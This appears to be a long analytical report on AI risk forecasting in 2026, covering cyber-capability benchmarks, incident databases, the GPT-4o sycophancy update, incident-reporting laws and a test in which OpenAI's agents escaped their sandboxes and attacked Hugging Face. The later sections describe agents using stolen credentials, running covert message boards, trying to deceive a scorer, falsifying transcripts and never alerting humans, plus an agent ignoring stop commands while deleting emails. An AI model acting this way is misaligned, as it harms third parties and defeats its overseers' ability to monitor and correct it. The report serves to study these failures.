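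*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) is the best source for the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributes claims that the two models were equally good at hacking partly to benchmark results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to tests that both models had nearly saturated.

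The seven months mostly measure skill at writing exploits. Epoch AI was much less sure about the ability to find flaws, because earlier models were already good at it. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its practical advantage may be saving people time, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

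### Eight months of progress in two

A larger claim concerns the model's general ability. Anthropic tracks this with its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. To look for an acceleration, it fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the steepest result, in which the pace rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4 after Opus 4.6. Two months at the new pace then equal

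$$2 \times \frac{67.4}{15.7} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

at the old one. But the ratio depends heavily on where the second line starts. If it starts at Opus 4.5, the pace rises only from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. On that fit, about eight months of progress took four and a half. The same analysis also reads scores of roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. A gain of eight points would have taken about six months at the old pace, which is also the figure given by Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Six months in two is the safer reading.

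Even that depends on a single model. With the break at Opus 4.6, the steeper line has only two points, so any error in either score directly changes the slope. Errors are likely because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Release dates are also an unreliable way to time progress. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been about 2.1 instead of 4.3. Todd adds that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index, so part of the jump may have been catching up.

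AECI scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty. A company may improve fastest on the tests it watches most closely. When outsiders converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview appeared to be roughly on trend. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while high scores on the public index depend more on mathematics. If so, the AECI exaggerates the jump in general ability but may give better warning of hacking ability, which relies on programming and agent skills.

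The model's size may also explain part of the jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. If the jump came from an unusually large training run, it brought forward progress that was coming anyway, and later models should move back towards the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess that the run used about $10^{27}$ FLOP. That is roughly what Epoch AI's long-term trend in training compute would predict, in which case compute explains less of the surprise. The run could still have been a big step up for Anthropic if its previous models were below the industry trend. Anthropic credits specific advances by human researchers, which it has not described publicly.

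### Whether later models returned to the old line

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was on the old AECI trend in general ability. This is weak evidence about the future, because Opus 4.7 was a cheaper model and Anthropic must have built most of it before it could benefit from Mythos Preview.

The larger models kept improving after the jump, but more slowly. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test made up of complete attacks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the next pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5's results, and that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

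If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April, that trend would have reached the model's level in November. The modest gains over the summer fit a single jump, with the trend gradually catching up, better than a permanently faster trend. Scores for the autumn models on Epoch AI's cyber index would test this better. In general ability, Claude Fable 5.2 was again well above Epoch AI's trend in November.

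### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and to maintainers of open-source software, to help them find and fix flaws in their own products. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that the model's skill at writing exploits was a primary reason for the restriction. They were most concerned that it could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. The system card states in a footnote that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of these steps, so Anthropic acted on the test results voluntarily.

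The value of the head start depends on how soon attackers get similar tools. Open-weight models are the main worry, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A gap of four to seven months from 7 April would give defenders until some time between early August and early November.

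That is a tight schedule for fixing thousands of flaws. Anthropic has people check each serious report before sending it to the software's maintainers, and it publishes details up to 135 days after a report. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that could be as late as 20 August, by which time the shortest estimate of the head start had run out.

The programme does seem to have found many vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models did a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It cautions that the new spending could have produced much of this increase even with older models. But it makes no difference to a software maker which model found a flaw,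 and the spending was itself a response to the warning. Even after a flaw is recorded, users remain exposed until they install the fix.

Glasswing's partners were never the only ones with access to strong hacking models. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in its first evaluation, and OpenAI released it to the public (with safeguards) in the same month. The lead over open models lasted longer. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly below the leading models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 could finish a simulated network attack but never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best closed models in the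 comparison gained full control 20 times on average.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

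The clearest figures come from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. AI is a suspected factor in many of the breaches, but nobody has established how many it contributed to. A few large campaigns, or one breach at a supplier shared by many firms, could also account for many of the reports.

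On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The three accounts agree on the timing, which makes it less likely that the rise is only a result of how attacks were reported. Still, investigators were probably looking harder for signs of AI after the publicity in the spring. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out, is evidence about a different danger.

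If the rise began on 1 September, the main warnings came this far ahead of it:

| Warning | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI publishes its eight-month doubling estimate | December 2025 | 8 to 9 months |
| Heelan reports the exploit tests | 18 January 2026 | over 7 months |
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | about 6 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | just under 5 months |

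Only Anthropic could act on the February date. Everyone else got about five months' notice from measurements of Mythos Preview, or six months counting to the infrastructure campaigns that the FBI dates to October.

### Whether Mythos Preview warned of these attacks

The warning and the event probably had different causes, in which case the lead time between them means little. Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to write new exploits for well-defended software. Attackers with that ability should have carried out attacks through previously unknown flaws, which updates and strong passwords would not have stopped. The NCSC described close to the opposite. The attackers also didn't have Mythos Preview, as far as anyone has reported, and the open models tested by July couldn't match it at exploits.

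The evidence fits better with older hacking abilities becoming cheap and widely available. GLM-5.2, the best open model in AISI's July study, came out in June. It matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated network attacks, so roughly the best hacking ability of the previous winter was free to download about three months before the attacks increased. Cost may have mattered as much as skill. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, which helps explain why the attacks are persistent but not clever. AISI also found that the open models' safeguards were only a minor obstacle.

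The number of capable attackers probably grew as well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that neither novices nor technically skilled people could solve in 2025, even with eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. Using agents that are now widely available, people with no security expertise can solve all of these challenges. RAND also notes that such tests measure only attack, and that AI may be helping defenders too.

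The newest models could still have contributed in two ways, though both are conjecture for now. Resold access might include strong closed models, although their safeguards would still apply. Attackers could also use every fix released after Glasswing to find weaknesses in unpatched systems. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits before most users had updated, and less capable models might do the same with easier flaws. Such attacks would look familiar and prompt updates would stop them, so they are consistent with the NCSC's account.

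The warning from Mythos Preview was right in its specific claim that a model could write serious exploits largely on its own, and AISI and Epoch AI found strong evidence for this. As a warning of the autumn attacks, it was at best partly right, because it predicted more AI-assisted hacking within months but not the kind that occurred. The trend lines missed the jump in April, but combined with the delay before open models catch up, they gave a reasonable forecast of what ordinary attackers would have by September. Heelan came closest to predicting the mechanism, saying that the volume of AI output would matter more than the number of skilled people, though Heelan's tests were also of exploit writing.

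It is harder to judge whether Glasswing prevented something worse. If open models gain Mythos Preview's exploit skills and attacks on the repaired software remain rare, that would be some evidence that the head start worked. Investigators could help by recording which model the attackers used in each breach and whether the exploited flaw already had a fix.

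## Incident databases and the GPT-4o sycophancy update

Two public collections hold the broadest record of AI incidents, including hacking, fraud, car crashes and faked photographs. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the older of the two, collects "harms or near harms realized in the real world". Anyone can submit a report, and most of the evidence comes from the news. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 new entries from May to July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. An earlier roundup listed 108 for the three months to January, and judging by the numbering, 109 were added in the three months between.

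The increase from 109 to 148 partly reflects what the editors chose to look for. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched back through the local press and added earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Other new entries describe events from 2021 and 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

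The second collection, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles from around the world into events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. A further model merges duplicates. The monitor held about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, up from roughly 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of about 33 a day.

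Many of the hazards are predictions or plans. The entries for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion of asset value, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The total therefore rises when people become more worried about AI, so it isn't independent evidence that they are right to worry.

The automatic sorting also makes mistakes. In one entry from the same day, it combined real breaches of Canadian government systems with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network, and labelled the whole entry an incident. Another entry appears to cover the same Canadian breaches. The OECD acknowledges that an article published more than four days after an event is also likely to become a separate entry.

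Both collections depend on news coverage, which leaves out most of what happens inside AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify recorded incidents, and it classifies only 2% as happening before the system was deployed. Failures during a developer's own tests might give the earliest warning, but the public seldom learns of them unless the developer discloses them.

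### Why reports can double while risk stays the same

The number of reports depends on three things:

$$R = N \times r \times s$$

Here $R$ is the number of incidents reported, $N$ is the exposure (how many times people use AI systems), $r$ is the rate of failure per use, and $s$ is the share of failures that someone reports. Suppose that use grows by 60% in a year and that journalists become somewhat more interested in AI:

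| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Failures per million uses | 1 | 1 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Share reported | 5% | 6.25% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

Reports double even though each use is as safe as before. More harm occurs in the second year because there are 600 more failures, but the systems have not become more dangerous. The count could also stay the same while the systems became more dangerous, if the failure rate doubled and the share of failures reported halved.

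The AIID's yearly count has been fairly easy to extrapolate. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that it grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 233 for 2024, so another year at that pace would give about 350. The actual figure for 2025 was 362, according to Globaia, which cites the next edition of the index. But this forecast was only of the number of database entries. AI use and media interest both grew over those years, and their effects on the count can't be separated from those of a change in the failure rate. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also notes that the database keeps revising its figures for past years.

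The OECD tries to correct for growing coverage by dividing incidents by all AI news, and finds that the share has fallen. This removes some of the effect of media interest, but the number of news stories is a poor substitute for the number of uses. For example, a surge in articles about AI companies' share prices would lower the figure even if AI were no safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the OECD's entries into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage. This helps show where attention is moving, but it has the same limitation.

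Developers could supply the missing exposure figures, since they know how often people use their systems. The share of incidents that get reported is much harder to find. Ecologists and epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the first list has half of the cases on the second, so it probably has about half of all cases, which suggests a true total of about 200. This method works only if the lists are independent. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low.

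A total also counts very different events equally. The OECD's December entries include faked photographs of two South Korean actors and the Canadian breach, which compromised 125,000 documents. Counting only the most relevant kind of incident helps but leaves few cases. Of the AIID's 148 new entries, 11 concerned AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. If the true average were 11 a quarter, chance could easily produce anything from 5 to 18, so even a large change in the underlying rate could go unnoticed for months.

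### What a clean record proves

An empty record is easier to analyse. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

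A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. A system with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. For a product that people use a million times a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures a day. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Other evidence, such as a test showing that the model lacks a necessary skill, can justify a lower figure. The limit holds only if the trials resemble real use and someone notices every failure. If testers notice one failure in ten, 300 trials with no observed failures are consistent with a true rate of about 10%. Three hundred versions of the same question also provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

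Years without a catastrophe provide very little reassurance by this method. The approximation is inaccurate with so few trials, but after three years without a catastrophe the exact formula gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, on the annual probability. That record would therefore be compatible with a better-than-even chance of a catastrophe each year. The calculation also assumes that the years are alike, which is hard to believe when the models change so much.

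The limit stops applying whenever the model changes. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year there. Trials of one version are direct evidence only about that version, and applying their result to the next one assumes that nothing relevant has changed. That assumption was badly wrong for an update OpenAI released in April 2025.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

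The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and could also reinforce their doubts, feed their anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in the model's reinforcement learning. These ratings are often useful, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

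It then reviewed the update in four ways:

| Check | What it showed about the update |
|---|---|
| Offline tests with fixed sets of questions | generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | nothing about sycophancy, which they did not cover |
| A/B trial, which gave the new version to a small number of users | users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" |

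OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned this work into a test that an update had to pass before release. The experts who were uneasy about the update were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against their vague impression, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

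Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B trial over the experts. In hindsight, the experts were clearly right to be concerned. How far a developer should trust such concerns in general depends on how often testers have them about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

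The A/B trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured whether users approved of the model, and sycophancy is a way of winning approval. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' approval, so the trial had the same flaw as the training and could not detect it. A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured approval more precisely.

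OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, feedback from users and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had tried the update on 300,000 people and found no serious harm, the $3/n$ rule would still allow a rate as high as one in 100,000, or 5,000 of those 500 million users.

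The formal tests therefore missed the problem, and the experts' unease was at most a weak warning, since they made no specific claim. The public record gave no usable warning either. One AIID entry concerns an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. The database dates the incident to March 2025, about a month before the update, but did not add the entry until mid-2026. If the allegation is true, the problem also predated the update, and restoring the previous version would not have removed it.

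Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, hallucination (making things up) or an unsuitable personality, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B results looked good. Its other plans included broader offline tests and an early-testing phase for volunteers.

The incident was most useful for showing OpenAI what to measure. Extending the trend in GPT-4o's test scores would not have revealed the problem, because the scores were good and none of them measured sycophancy. Once users had exposed it, OpenAI could write a test for sycophancy and apply it to every later version. But that test mainly guards against a repeat of the same failure. OpenAI concedes that its tests won't catch everything and that it relies partly on real-world use to find subtler problems. Finding problems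 this way is tolerable when a company can undo most of the damage in a few days, but much less so when the first failure could be irreversible.

### What aviation learns from near misses

The AIID compares itself to the databases that aviation uses to learn from experience. Airlines and regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes because a near miss can warn of a later crash, as one did in 1974. That autumn a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed high ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes identifying details, so pilots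 can admit mistakes with much less fear of punishment.

Near misses can also be used to estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to count. If there is one crash for every 1,000 near misses of a certain kind, then 50 near misses a year imply a crash about every 20 years. This works only if the ratio of near misses to crashes is fairly stable. In aviation it often can be, because airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades and know how many flights they make. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model might cause real harm much more often per near miss.

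Another problem is that the AIID depends mostly on journalists for its reports. It accepts near misses, but journalists seldom hear about harm that didn't happen. An AI Incident Database analysis notes that political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes can also affect which incidents news outlets cover. In aviation, pilots report their own mistakes directly, and the closest equivalent for AI would be reports from the engineers who run the models and can read the logs.

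Even a perfect reporting system might not help with the first catastrophe, which may have no precedent. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4, for instance, there was almost no record of people using AI to pursue biological weapons, and an attack could have come before any near miss.

The usual reply is that disasters often combine failures that have already occurred separately, with less at stake. In February 2026, according to another AIID entry, an AI agent tried to delete the emails of a director of alignment research at Meta despite her commands to stop. Little depended on those emails, but the same behaviour would matter a great deal in an agent that controlled a company's servers. The reply works well for tendencies like this one, which can show up while a model is still too weak or too restricted to do much damage, but poorly for new skills, because earlier models without a skill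 will not have had near misses with it.

### Laws that require incident reports

Since January 2026 California has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the SB 53 whose compute threshold came up earlier, defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
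- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

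A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report.

Only the last category covers near misses. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights unless someone was hurt. Ordinary harm to users also falls outside the law, so an update like the one to GPT-4o would almost certainly not qualify. Mission Local reported that a state official told a hearing in August that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the four categories did not apply to the attack and that the fourth was doubtful. OpenAI has since asked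 the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*).

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to METR (2026). Illinois passed a third such law in July 2026. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as a coordinated set with shared definitions and says Illinois also requires independent audits. Shorter deadlines will get reports to officials sooner, but because the laws share definitions, all three states will probably fail to capture many of the same near misses. The EU's AI Act, which already requires reports from providers of the largest models, has a lower bar for harm. A death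 or serious harm to one person's health can be enough to require a report.

None of these laws has yet produced published data that could support a forecast. California's reports are confidential and exempt from its public records law. Developers and members of the public can file them through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which does not show how many have been filed. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information only.

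If the first summary listed no incidents, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the state's definition excludes so much and nobody would know how many uses of AI the summary covered. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out California's SB 53, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. To estimate a failure rate, California would also need data that the law does not require, including many more kinds of near miss than the one it covers and the number of tasks that AI systems performed.

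## The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Before the attack, OpenAI's logs contained several near misses of the same kind.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that gives a model a known flaw in real software and asks it to write a working exploit. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products so the scores would show the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

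Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

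### The warnings of May and June

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI dates the first related incident to 8 May. The last column here counts the days to 11 July, when agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems:

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time | Days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task and no internet access tries to get out of its sandbox and fails | no one, as far as OpenAI reports | 64 |
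| 12–13 May | Agents that should be isolated leave each other notes on a shared software service. Another agent uses a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file | no one, as far as OpenAI reports | 59–60 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Others use six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there | an internal team sees some of the unauthorised messages and internet access | 46 |
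| 26–27 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test gain administrator control of the shared service | on-call staff, after an automatic alert about related activity | 14–15 |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the service crash | incident responders and their leaders | 6–7 |

The incident of 13 May resembles a small version of the attack. An agent could not finish its task, guessed that Hugging Face might have what it needed, and used someone else's credentials to look. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on Hugging Face on 26 May was connected to the July attack, but an earlier incident can warn of a later one even if it did not cause it.

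The on-call staff who handled the June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. This advice was clearly a mistake in hindsight, but the decision was harder at the time because a hacking test produces suspicious activity by design. How reasonable the advice was depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

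OpenAI acted only when the service crashed. Its responders blocked the flaw that the agents had used, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Two groups of staff had already seen agents using the board, but the leaders of the July response didn't know it existed or understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

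The responders correctly treated the incident as evidence of a flaw in the software. It was also evidence that the agents would look for flaws whenever they got stuck, which a patch could not change. Anyone who had connected the May and June incidents would have had good reason to expect another attempt as soon as the tests resumed.

Outsiders could not have done this, because they first heard of the earlier break-in at OpenAI in August, when the company described it at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) then reported on 26 August that an internal team had seen warning signs in May. The team had seen part of the problem 46 days before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public did not learn of this until 46 days after it.

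The evaluator METR had given a more general public warning. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without their developer's knowledge or control. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR published the report on 19 May and mainly concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a minimal rogue deployment. According to the same summary, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR's report was a good forecast of the kind of behaviour to expect, but Hugging Face couldn't have learned from it that it was a likely target.

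### What the tests had measured

Capability tests had shown that the newest models could write serious exploits. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) quotes the results that ExploitGym's creators published on 11 May. Of 898 tasks, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. A month earlier, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of similar skills.

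A sandbox is software, so it can have unknown flaws. A developer whose last model could exploit 13% of a difficult set of real flaws therefore had reason to doubt that a sandbox would contain its next model. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound. It used the capability scores to decide what safeguards its products needed, but to collect them it ran its strongest models without the usual safeguards, which created the opportunity for the attack.

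Capability scores are also a poor guide to which models will misbehave. ExploitGym's creators noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit. This lowered their scores, but developers should want an agent to stop when its task is impossible. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. The test included 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

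OpenAI had no comparable test of propensity before the attack. It has since built one that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a propensity measured in one setting may be a very poor estimate of the propensity in another.

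OpenAI did have the data for a propensity trend. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and OpenAI can search this text for signs of misbehaviour. When it searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and the limits of their tools. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen. OpenAI had tuned the search using what it learned from the attack, so an analyst in June might have seen a weaker trend. But a rising rate of rule-breaking during training is the kind of departure from a baseline that should prompt a closer look.

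Evidence of propensity would have been more likely than capability scores to stop the attack. The alert of 27 June identified a specific test run as dangerous. High capability scores don't do that, though they are a reason to build stronger sandboxes for each new model. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, it used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

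After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone in the position of the June on-call staff would therefore have to show that continuing was safe. The new rule will also stop some harmless runs, but that does little harm compared with an attack on another company. Anthropic's rule for biological weapons similarly requires safeguards when the company can't rule out a danger.

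### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack: two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. In less than a week they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

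The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring software worked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the software to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have just submitted the flags.

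Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the investigators found only three to six examples of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though all the cases the investigators saw were small.

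Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who had underestimated time horizons in January, was one of the three. She wrote afterwards that her picture of the attack had been fundamentally wrong. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and had thought that reports of agents leaving each other notes might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She had also believed that the agents were trying to get the answer key. She had not expected them to put their own tasks at risk to help the group, or to work so hard to alter their transcripts.

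OpenAI's first statement mistakenly described the agents as seeking test solutions, and Willison and Platformer both repeated this. The agents' motive matters for predicting future incidents. If agents attack to steal answers, developers can keep the answers somewhere safer, but attacks intended to fool the scorer also make test results less trustworthy, including those meant to warn of danger.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted anything important that it removed. They relied heavily on AI models to read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they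 could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's own incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems during hacking tests. It announced three incidents on 30 July. In a September assessment, it added another, a precursor from January 2026 that nobody had read until Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

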